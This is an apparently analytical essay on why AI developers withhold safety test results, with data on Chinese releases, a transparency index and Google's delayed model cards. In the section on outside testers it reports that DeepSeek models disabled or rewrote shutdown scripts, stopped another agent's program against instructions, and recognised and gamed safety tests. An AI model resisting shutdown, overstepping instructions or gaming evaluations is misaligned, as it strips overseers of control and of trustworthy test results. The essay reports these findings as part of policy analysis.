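When a new rule forces sellers to disclose, the change in sales can show whether buyers had understood the sellers' silence. The earlier version of *To Review or Not to Review* describes a study of American salad dressings by Alan Mathios. Before fat labels became compulsory, most low-fat dressings carried one, but only 15% of high-fat dressings did. Once every dressing had to carry a label, the market share of high-fat dressings fell by about 20%. Buyers who already took a missing label to mean high fat would have had little reason to switch.

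Silence can also result from sellers' mistakes. In 1895 the *Commercial & Financial Chronicle*, then the main source of American financial news, started a quarterly supplement with information on almost every streetcar company. Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos (2020), in *Learning to Disclose*, found that a quarter of the companies withheld their earnings from the first issue. The companies knew their earnings, and the newspaper's subscribers paid for publication. Local competitors would have learned little from the disclosures, because they could already see how busy the streetcars were. Investors already had experience judging railway companies.

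By the eighth issue, in November 1896, almost all the companies were disclosing. Among those still silent, the better companies tended to start disclosing first, as the unraveling argument predicts. Bourveau and colleagues conclude that some companies did not think far enough ahead at first and then learned, although they acknowledge that other models of learning could explain the same pattern. Trends over time may therefore help identify the cause of silence. The streetcar companies disclosed more as they gained experience with investors who understood what silence implied, while film studios withheld more from audiences who apparently did not understand this.

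## Chinese developers: 857 model releases, 31 with published safety results

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis checked for published safety results on 857 models that nine Chinese AI developers (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun) released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters story, 31 releases had a published result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model. Nine of those had the result available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, or 94.9%, and the remaining 13 fall into neither group.

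Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, explains that the count included only specific results for a particular model version, covering harmful answers, attempts to get round the model's restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities. A developer that published one safety score for a whole family of models could therefore count as silent. Some American developers would also do badly by this strict standard, since Abraham and Bucknall found that only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested.

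Developers published safety results for 16 models after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Of the nine documents available at launch, four described how the model behaves. Only three documents covered the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment. Among reasoning models, a recent type that works through a problem step by step before answering, 93% had no published result, so the early years do not explain the silence.

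### How many models the companies tested

China Economic Review notes that the companies may have tested their models privately. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did, which is the uncertainty Dye described. If this uncertainty is the only reason for silence, and safety quality is evenly spread, the silent share equals √(1−q). A share of 0.949 implies q is about 0.10. The table shows how the estimate changes with the counting method.

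| Results counted as published | Silent share | Implied q | Releases tested | Results hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 (the 31, plus the 13 in neither group) | 94.9% | 0.10 | 86 | 42 |
| 31 | 96.4% | 0.07 | 61 | 30 |
| 9 (at or before launch only) | 98.9% | 0.02 | 18 | 9 |

If the companies tested many more models than this, uncertainty about testing cannot explain their silence by itself. Dye's model would predict 251 published results if they had tested half of their releases, and 586 if they had tested 90%. With half tested and 44 published, about 90% of the tested releases would have no published results, while uncertainty about testing and naive buyers can explain at most half. To explain the 90%, the effective cost of publishing would have to be about 42 points. That could mean publishing is very costly, or that buyers pay little for safety.

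The estimate of 0.10 is fragile, though. The nine companies released an average of 95 models each, and many of these are minor variants, such as a smaller version or an update. A company that tests one model in every family of ten would have a q of 0.10 without neglecting anything important. If it published that one result, a buyer could learn something about the variants too.

The figures describe the habits of nine companies rather than 857 separate decisions, because a company that has decided not to publish safety results will add dozens of silent releases to the count. The estimate also depends on how quality is spread across models. With the uneven spread used earlier (four in five models scoring 10 and the rest 90), the same silent share implies a q of about 0.26. Even so, no reasonable adjustment seems likely to bring the estimate near the 0.9 or more that one would expect for routine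 tests at large companies.

### What Chinese rules require

No Chinese rule requires developers of the most advanced models to test for dangerous abilities, according to Antipov, who reports that the rules mostly cover applications, content and the behaviour of AI agents. A national standards committee published a new safety framework in September 2026 that discusses models deceiving their evaluators and escaping from isolated computers, but it sets no binding limits. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* cites an interview with the law professor Zhang Linghan, who says that the rules do not require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

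Reporting safety results to the government may reduce a company's incentive to publish them. A regulator that already has the results does not need to interpret the company's public silence, so publishing cannot improve the company's standing with it. Publishing could then persuade only ordinary customers, who may care less about the results.

China also keeps a register of AI services that could influence public opinion. By April 2025 it contained 3,739 tools from about 2,353 firms, according to a summary of a research paper on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Officials periodically publish lists of approved services and often give rejected applicants little explanation. A listing shows customers that the government has approved a service, but not how the service performed in any test.

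The government and foreign customers may also differ on what counts as a good result. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek* argues that Chinese regulation has made DeepSeek's models well suited to steering public opinion towards state policy. A developer whose tests show that its model reliably avoids forbidden political topics could still see no benefit in showing those results to programmers abroad.

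Some testing clearly takes place. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two. These 15 models are about a sixth of the 86 that the calculation above allows for nine companies over almost six years.

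However, CAICT withholds the model names in most of the results it reports. For example, it said that attacks had tripled the rate of harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, but ChinAI quotes no name. The developers of every other reasoning model would gain by proving that the result was not theirs. CAICT invited companies to register for its 2026 evaluations and promised certificates and published results. Because companies choose whether to enter, a missing certificate could again mean either a bad result or no test.

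In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the government is also building its own safety benchmark for large models. The benchmark addresses concerns such as data leaks and false statements by models. If every developer had to take the same test, customers would at least know that a result exists.

### What DeepSeek disclosed

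DeepSeek describes its technology in unusual detail, but the table of contents of its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists no section on safety. It lists sections on Chinese writing, search, office work and programming. The company has also published an explanation of how its models work, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, in which it warned users about false answers and misuse, according to Chow in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*. General warnings of this kind apply to any model and do not help a buyer compare one with another.

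Digitimes cited a *South China Morning Post* report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of severe risks, with no information about its scope or timing. If the report is right, DeepSeek had run at least one relevant test and was hiding the result.

Experts quoted by Digitimes said Chinese firms keep risk information private because the authorities are alert to the dangers of AI and the firms do not want to weaken market confidence. Trouble with officials is a disclosure cost, but a loss of confidence can explain silence only if it would spread from the tested model to AI in general, as bad news about smoking threatened every cigarette brand.

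DeepSeek has recently become more open. It commissioned an outside evaluation of V4 Pro 0813, which it released on August 13, 2026. The results appeared on November 25 (Faisal, 2026, *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*), fifteen weeks after the release and six weeks after the SemiAnalysis count made the news. A Beijing organization did the testing. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and did not review, revise or veto the findings. These terms make the report more credible than a developer's own summary. But DeepSeek chose which model to submit, and it had probably formed an opinion of that model's safety by then.

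On December 3, DeepSeek published a risk policy covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes its three tiers. L1 is for models below the strongest existing open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run). L2 is for models that match or exceed the strongest open-weight models, and L3 is for those that also match the best models from any company. DeepSeek may release L1 models once they pass a safety assessment, but a committee must approve the release of weights for L2 and L3 models. The assessment of V4 Pro 0813 found its dangerous abilities below those of the strongest open-weight models in all five areas tested, which seems to put it in L1.

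The policy promises tests but, as far as press accounts show, does not promise to publish the results. It calls for internal written records for L3 models. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), every model whose weights DeepSeek plans to release must also undergo tests in all four areas. If buyers believe this, q is now close to 1 for DeepSeek's future open-weight models, and the company should start publishing its results if uncertain testing explains its silence. If it stays silent, the likelier reasons are disclosure costs and buyers who do not mind the silence.

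### What outside testers found

Outsiders can test DeepSeek's models without waiting for the company to publish results, because it releases the weights and anyone with enough computing power can run an exact copy. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, ran DeepSeek V4 on rented processors and reproduced the company's reported score on a set of difficult science questions. Customers of a company that keeps its weights private cannot check a score this way.

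Testers can also use DeepSeek's public API, as the Beijing group Fangcun AI did for V4.1 Flash-1017. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) carries a Reuters account of Fangcun's 34 evaluations. Fangcun received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. It found the model safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including one on blackmail. But when the model's input showed that a shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2%. In another test, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

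These results appeared within eleven days of the model's release on October 17. Developers who published late had a median delay of 42 days. Outside testers can therefore give buyers feedback as promptly as they seem to need it.

Concordia AI tested V4 Pro 0813 with and without guardrails, the filters a company can add around a model. The model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Attackers who adapted their methods to the model lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points. People who download the weights do not get DeepSeek's own guardrails, so one published score could not describe the safety of both the download and the API.

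Concordia also compared V4 Pro with other models, including GLM-5.3, and found that with guardrails V4 Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models. Buyers who took DeepSeek's earlier silence to mean that its model was the worst of the group would apparently have been wrong. One comparison can't establish why DeepSeek stayed silent, but the result is more consistent with DeepSeek not having tested the model, or having found publication too costly, than with it hiding an especially bad result.

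Outside tests are less reliable when models recognize them, and this problem may grow. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had almost never recognized tests a few months earlier but now did so nearly as often as American models. Both Fangcun and Concordia saw signs of this in DeepSeek's models. A model that recognizes a shutdown test may behave differently in real use, so outsiders' figures could be too high or too low.

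Outside testing may also discourage developers from publishing. A developer that expects someone else to test its model and report the score within weeks can save the cost of doing so itself. The public may still be better informed about popular open-weight models, but it will learn less about obscure models that outsiders don't test, or about risks such as biological weapons that require rare skills to measure.

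### Whether users minded the silence

DeepSeek's missing results do not seem to have deterred users or investors. According to Fangcun, V4.1 Flash-1017 was the most-used model in its first week on OpenRouter, a platform where programmers can choose among many companies' models. It processed about 33.6 trillion tokens (the small units of text that models read and write), shortly after news organizations had reported the SemiAnalysis count. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reported that the company was raising at least $12 billion in the same week as the Reuters story, though investors on that scale can ask to see results in private.

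Fully rational buyers might have behaved in much the same way as these users, so the users' behavior doesn't show that they are naive. When 94.9% of releases are silent, buyers can infer little about a model from its silence. With q = 0.10, a silent model in the running example is worth 48.7, only 1.3 points less than an average one. If the companies had tested every model and stayed silent because of costs, silent models would average 47.4. A fully naive buyer would value them at 50. Differences this small would hardly show up in usage figures, especially for a cheap model.

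Users may also care about things other than safety tests. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* recounts that early in 2025, Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked or banned DeepSeek's app on government devices, and NASA and the US Navy told staff not to use it. They were concerned about national security and how the app handled data, not about a missing test for dangerous abilities.

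Customer demand may also determine which alarming results developers publish. In December 2026 the Chinese developer MiniMax launched its M4 model and announced that it could break published encryption schemes, escape from an isolated test environment and attack the company's own systems. MiniMax restricted some of these abilities in the public version, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. Results like these are bad news to a regulator but appeal to programmers who want a capable model, so a developer has a commercial reason to publish them. It has no such reason to publish a test showing how easily its safeguards fail.

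## Thirteen developers compared on what they disclose

Developers outside China are also more willing to publish results that help sell a model than results that might count against it. The broadest evidence comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT released in December 2025. They assessed one leading model from each of 13 companies, as of May 2025. Nine of the companies are American, and the others are Alibaba and DeepSeek from China, Mistral from France and AI21 Labs from Israel.

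### How the index works

A company gets one point for each of 100 items of information it makes public. The items cover how the company built its model, the model's abilities and risks, and what happens once people use it. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then had a week to respond, and their corrections and additions raised the average score by almost ten points.

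The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the business software company Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

The average was 58 in 2024, but the two figures measure different things. Stanford University (2025) cautions that this was the first edition to change the criteria. Fifty-five of the 100 items are new, only nine are unchanged, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower in 2025. Some of them did become more secretive. OpenAI, for example, named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025.

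### Lists of risks without results

Twelve of the 13 companies published results of ability tests when they released their models. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI met the index's standard for publishing risk results at release. The table shows how many companies described each subject and how many published results on it.

| Subject | Companies that published a list | Companies that published test results |
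|---|---|---|
| Abilities | 7 | 12 |
| Risks | 9 | 4 |
| Safeguards added during training | 8 | 3 |

More companies gave results for their model's abilities than said which abilities they had trained it for. Most companies listed risks and safeguards, but fewer than half of those said how the model performed on them. Buyers learn little from a list of risks because it contains no bad news about a particular model.

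The gap between 12 and four is partly a result of the scoring rules. A company got the point for abilities if it published clear results for several of them, even if those results were incomplete. To get the point for risks, it needed precise figures for most of the risks on its own list. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google listed ten risks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and published results for the four most severe, including cyberattacks and weapons. It gave only broad figures for the other six, which were types of harmful content, so it didn't get the point, though it probably would have with a shorter list.

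IBM got full marks on risk. Its report gives scores for seven harms, including deception, violence and leaks of personal data, but has no separate score for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The scores are also for Granite 3.0, although the index assessed Granite 3.3. A company can therefore get a point for risk results without publishing the results that matter most.

Still, some companies clearly treat capability and safety results differently. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, while claiming that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google published a model card only later. According to Fortune, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model a "frontier model". Yet OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published a safety evaluation. OpenAI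 still got its point in the index, which looked only at its o3 model.

### Why companies publish results for abilities but not risks

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that companies publish ability results because they help sell models, while risk results could bring more liability and lawsuits. In the running example's terms, a point of perceived ability is worth more to a developer than a point of perceived safety (v is higher), and publishing a risk result costs more than publishing an ability result (c is higher).

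The other explanations can be tested against the same numbers. The table shows what would have to be true for each to be the only reason for silence, assuming that quality is evenly spread and that companies that did not score the point disclosed nothing.

| | Ability results | Risk results |
|---|---|---|
| Silent companies | 1 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Uncertain testing: share that tested (q) | 0.99 | 0.52 |
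| Disclosure cost: effective cost (c/v) | 3.8 | 34.6 |
| Naive buyers: degree of naivety (χ) | 0.08 | No value fits |

General naivety among buyers cannot explain why companies publish ability results more often than risk results, because each company sells to the same buyers in both cases. If these buyers ignored missing results of every kind, companies would hide poor ability results as often as poor risk results. Companies publish nearly all ability results, which implies a χ of at most 0.08. At that value, only one company in 13 would hide its risk results.

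Buyers could, however, be naive only about risks, because they get much better feedback on a model's abilities than on its dangers. Even then, naivety by itself would lead at most half of the companies to hide their risk results, and nine of the 13 were silent. This is weak evidence against naivety as the only explanation, since nine or more companies would be silent 13% of the time if each had an even chance of staying silent.

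Uncertain testing fits these companies better than it fit the Chinese releases. A q of 0.52 means that about seven of the 13 companies had tested most of the risks on their lists and three of those seven were hiding the results. This is believable for a full set of risk tests, though less so for each test separately. A q of 0.99 for abilities is also reasonable, because every developer measures its model's abilities while building it.

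If costs are the whole explanation, the effective cost must be nine times as high for risk results as for ability results. This would be true if, for example, risk results cost three times as much to publish and buyers paid a third as much for safety as for ability.

The documents companies publish most readily give some support to the liability explanation. All 13 publish their terms of use, which set out who is responsible when something goes wrong and, according to the index, can help a developer defend itself in court. But liability doesn't easily explain why American companies differ so much. Anthropic and OpenAI face the same courts as Google, Meta and Amazon, yet only Anthropic and OpenAI met the standard for risk results.

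Companies mostly cite competition and security as reasons for withholding information. Anthropic described information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 items. Google cited reasons such as trade secrets and the danger of reverse engineering, mainly for items about computing power and its model's design. When the index asked for the code and prompts behind its risk tests, Google replied only that it does not disclose them. These answers are poor evidence that fear of liability plays no part, because a company worried about lawsuits would have little reason to say so.

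Some companies disclose more when asked. An earlier study looked at 16 companies that had promised the White House they would protect their models from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their protections, and the index attributes part of the improvement to its own requests. Companies must have had little to lose by publishing this information if a questionnaire and a public score were enough to persuade them. The same approach may not work for risk results, because a bad test result is much more likely to harm a company than a description of its security measures.

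### Companies that sell to businesses

If business customers are quicker than consumers to become suspicious when a company stays silent, companies that sell mainly to businesses should publish more. Dye's 1998 model of sophisticated investors also implies this. The researchers sorted companies by whether they offered a mobile app for consumers, gave other companies' software direct access, or did both. The averages below are calculated from the researchers' published scores.

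| Main customers | Companies | Overall score | Ability items | Risk items | Published risk results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM, Writer | 68 | 63% | 60% | 2 of 4 |
| Both | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | 30 | 32% | 23% | 2 of 7 |
| Consumers | Meta, Midjourney | 23 | 25% | 10% | 0 of 2 |

Companies that sell to businesses disclose more about both abilities and risks than the other two groups do. They also disclose nearly as much about risks as about abilities, while the other groups disclose noticeably less about risks. This fits the idea that business customers are better at noticing missing safety results. But the only two consumer companies are Midjourney and Meta, and Meta gives its models away for other companies to use, so they are hardly typical sellers to naive buyers.

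*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* offers a simpler explanation, that business customers need the information. A company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, including legal ones, so it may want to know where the training data came from. IBM advertises Granite to such customers partly as trustworthy, and mentions rival models trained on pirated data. These customers may demand documents before they sign a contract, whether or not they infer anything from a developer's silence. The gap between the groups is in fact largest for items about training data and computing power, where companies that sell to businesses score about five times as high as the others.

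The choice of companies also makes the business group look better. All four of its members wrote their own reports, and companies that did so scored about twice as high as those that left it to the researchers, partly because a company can add information that nobody outside could have found. Self-reporting doesn't explain the business group's whole lead, because among the seven companies that wrote their own reports, the four that sell to businesses averaged 68 and the other three averaged 36. But the index couldn't score companies that refused to take part and that the researchers chose not to assess themselves. One company that refused said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a company focused on business customers.

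The size and danger of a developer's models may affect how much it discloses more than its type of customer does. Amazon sells to businesses but scored 39, close to Google's 41. The three top scorers build smaller and cheaper models than the largest developers do. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer estimated the cost of its model at $7–8 million. Models of this size are less likely to give useful help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so their developers have less bad news to hide. These developers also have fewer technical secrets that rivals would want.

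### Why the largest American developers score alike

Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on the safety of advanced AI, are in the index. All scored in the middle: Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. The index suggests that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a very high one. The index's researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

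The five companies' results on individual items are less alike than their totals. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 items, and Amazon and Google on 82, but Meta matched each of the other four on fewer than 70. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are not members, matched on 88. Similar companies can evidently make similar choices without belonging to the same organization, perhaps because they face the same rivals and lawsuits. Copyright cases, for instance, give all the large American developers a reason to keep quiet about training data, and all of them can afford staff to write detailed usage policies.

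The developers also differed on risk, which the totals don't show. Anthropic and OpenAI each got 60% of the points for risk items, Amazon 40%, and Google and Meta 20%. Anthropic and OpenAI scored only 25% on abilities, because they did not meet the index's standards for explaining and reproducing their ability tests. If unraveling had worked fully, the risk results from Anthropic and OpenAI would have made buyers suspicious of Amazon, Google and Meta, and those three would then have published their own. Either that pressure was too weak or the three had stronger reasons to resist it.

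### Promises to test

Many developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to find and manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 of these on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so low scores are not surprising. The scores cover only the companies' written commitments, not whether the companies follow them.

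A believable promise to test raises buyers' estimate of q, even if the developer doesn't promise to publish. In the running example, a promise that raised q from 0.5 to 0.9 would lower the value of silence from 41.4 to 24. A developer that wants to be able to hide bad results therefore has a reason to keep its promises vague.

Most of the promises are vague about when tests will happen. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for committing to a regular schedule. Anthropic got full marks because its 2025 framework tied tests to both fixed intervals and increases in computing power. The South Korean company Naver promised to test every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. If Naver published nothing for a year, its customers would have good reason to think that it was hiding results or had broken its promise, but customers of a company that promised to test "as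 appropriate" could not draw either conclusion.

Both studies cover Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Of these six, Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest framework scores and are the only two that met the index's standard for risk results. More specific promises may have given Anthropic and OpenAI more to lose by staying silent, but companies that care more about safety would probably both make stronger promises and publish more results.

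A promise raises q only while buyers believe it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, even though its framework included a commitment to share evaluation results. A customer who had trusted that commitment would have suspected a bad result, while one who had learned to ignore such commitments would have wondered whether xAI had run the tests at all.

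## Google's Deep Think: tests said to have been run but not published

In February 2026 Google told critics that it had tested a new release. That should have settled whether it had run the tests, but it published no safety results in the first week after the release.

### The week without results

Deep Think is a mode of Google's Gemini models for hard problems in science, mathematics and engineering. In the blog post *Gemini 3 Deep Think* on February 12, Google announced a major upgrade for subscribers to its AI Ultra plan and for selected researchers and companies. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that test whether a model can work out unfamiliar logical patterns. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), issued with the launch, covers eight tests of ability but none of safety.

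Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) commits the company to a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for Deep Think. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which gives the group's account, a spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had also run further safety tests, and that these showed the model was "safe to launch". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google still did not think its framework required new tests, but promised to share its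 test results shortly.

On February 19 Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, described the model as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think. Google's first answer to the Midas Project was therefore misleading at best, although Gemini 3.1 Pro does build on Gemini 3 Pro. For seven days, customers had apparently used an unannounced model while Google pointed to Gemini 3 Pro's results.

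Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) included the missing results. Google had run a full evaluation in five areas, mostly in Deep Think mode, and found that the model did not reach any "critical capability level", the point at which Google thinks a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. In hacking, the model reached the alert threshold, a lower early-warning level, but Gemini 3 Pro had already done so. The card does not date the tests, so outsiders still cannot confirm that Google finished them before February 12.

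### Whether Google owed anyone a new test

A developer's silence about test results is suspicious only if buyers expect results. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that critics of the Deep Think release had missed the point. Brown said that a model's ability depends on how much computing power people use on each question, and that anyone willing to pay for enough of it could already get more out of existing models than Deep Think offered. Brown therefore thought developers should measure what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computing per task, after which switching on a mode like Deep Think would rarely require a new evaluation.

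Brown responded to the release while people still believed that it ran on the old model. Without Deep Think, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, so about 86% of the release's improvement over Gemini 3 Pro came from the new model. Mowshowitz had also raised an objection that applies even if the model is unchanged. He argued that Google's method of using extra computing needed its own tests if it was better than what customers could build themselves, and that otherwise Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with such methods from the start.

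Google's results give Brown some support on hacking, where Deep Think mode did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for computing costs. But nobody outside the company could know this until Google published the card.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the wording of Google's framework matters. Google revised it in April 2026, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says the revision makes it clearer when and how the company reassesses new versions of a model.

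### What the assurance was worth

Google's statement that it had run extra tests should have removed most of the uncertainty, in Dye's model, about whether it had tested. In the running example, if the statement raises q from 0.75 to 0.99, the value of silence falls from 33.3 to 9.1. A sceptical buyer would therefore think less of Deep Think after hearing that Google had tested it without publishing the results.

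Google also said that the model had passed. Suppose "safe to launch" means a score of at least 20, and buyers believe Google's claim. They should value the model at exactly 20, for the same reason that Grossman's buyers take "at least six apples" to mean six. A developer with a score of 60 would gain by publishing the number. Google sets its own standard for a launch, so outsiders don't know whether that standard is closer to 20 or to 70.

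Buyers may also doubt Google's claim that it ran the tests. A company that had run none could say the same with no immediate penalty, although it would risk legal trouble if the truth came out. Google had just given an inaccurate answer about which model it was selling, so there was reason to treat its second answer with caution. But its promise to share the results soon made a short silence less alarming.

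### Why Google might have waited

The time needed to write up the results can't explain much of the delay. The safety results in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card fill a table of about two pages, and the details are in an earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro. For Deep Think's launch, Google had found time to have independent experts check the model's answers to Olympiad problems. It had also shown that it could delay a release for safety testing. *Google Rolls Out Gemini 3 Deep Think to AI Ultra Users* (eWeek, 2025) reports that when Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it held back the first Gemini 3 Deep Think for about two weeks of testing.

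A more plausible reason for the delay is that an accurate safety report on February 12 could have revealed Gemini 3.1 Pro a week before Google was ready to announce it. This would explain why the results came out with the new model, but it is a guess, and Google did not give this reason in its reported statements. Google could also have published the scores without naming the underlying model. It had given the previous generation of Deep Think its own document, *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

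The published results are consistent with Google's claim that the model was safe to launch, at least by the company's own standard, and do not suggest that Google was hiding a failure. The only alert threshold the model reached was one that its predecessor had already reached. Google had published worse news in August 2025, when, according to The Decoder, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have reached the early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

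But the 2026 card is only a summary. On three tests of whether a model can work out and use details of its own situation, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time, which no other model had done consistently. Google judged its performance on other such tests too uneven to reach the alert threshold. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, its average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27, where 1 is roughly the human standard. Google reported that this was also below the threshold, which the card does not give. Mowshowitz thought brief summaries were much better than nothing but still unacceptable for such a capable model.

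Google may also have expected to lose little by waiting. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that companies have bad incentives if those that publish nothing get a free pass while those that disclose risks face scrutiny. In the theory, scrutiny that falls only on companies that publish is a disclosure cost, and buyers who give silent companies a free pass are naive.

### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

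Google had been slower a year earlier. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card. On April 2 a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) reported that Google considered the release "experimental". Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage, according to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025).

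Such a label can make silence look innocent. Buyers who take "experimental" to mean that testing is unfinished will lower their estimate of q, which raises the value of silence. Google undermined this reading by saying it had already tested the model.

The first card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), came out on April 16. It listed tests for dangerous abilities among the evaluations Google had carried out, but gave no results from them and promised a report "coming soon". It gave results for ordinary content safety as changes from an older model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the document "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that Bankston considered two explanations, that Google had not finished its tests or that it had adopted a policy of withholding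 results until the model was available to every user. Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

Google added the dangerous-ability results in a version of the card dated May 9. The model had reached the alert threshold for hacking, though not the critical level, and Google planned to test more often as a result. This least favourable finding was among the last to appear, but that is only weak evidence that Google delayed bad news, because it published all its dangerous-ability results together, including the reassuring ones.

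The table compares the two releases.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Updated Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Release | March 25, 2025 | February 12, 2026 |
| First safety results | April 16 (22 days later) | February 19 (7 days later) |
| First dangerous-ability results | May 9 (45 days later) | February 19 (7 days later) |

Critics remained dissatisfied after a longer report appeared in late June. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing Google of breaking promises it made at a 2024 international summit. Google answered that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AISI, had checked Gemini 2.5. In April, Google had not answered when Fortune asked whether AISI had tested the model.

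### Delay as a temporary silence

For a customer who chooses a model on the day of its release, a result published six weeks later is no more useful than one never published. The effect on the developer depends on how long the delay lasts compared with the model's commercial life.

Suppose buyers value a silent developer's model at 33.3, and the model stays current for 238 days, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did before Gemini 3 Pro came out. A developer with a result of 80 that publishes 45 days late loses 46.7 points for 19% of the 238 days, or 8.8 points on average over the whole period. A developer with a result of 10 gains an average of 4.4 points from the same delay. So a developer with a bad result has a reason to wait even if it knows it must publish eventually.

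A seven-day delay matters less. If a model stays current for 93 days, as Gemini 3 Pro did, a developer with a result of 80 loses only 3.5 points by publishing a week late. A small benefit, such as keeping a product launch secret, could make up for that loss. Both effects are larger if most customers choose a model at launch and rarely switch.

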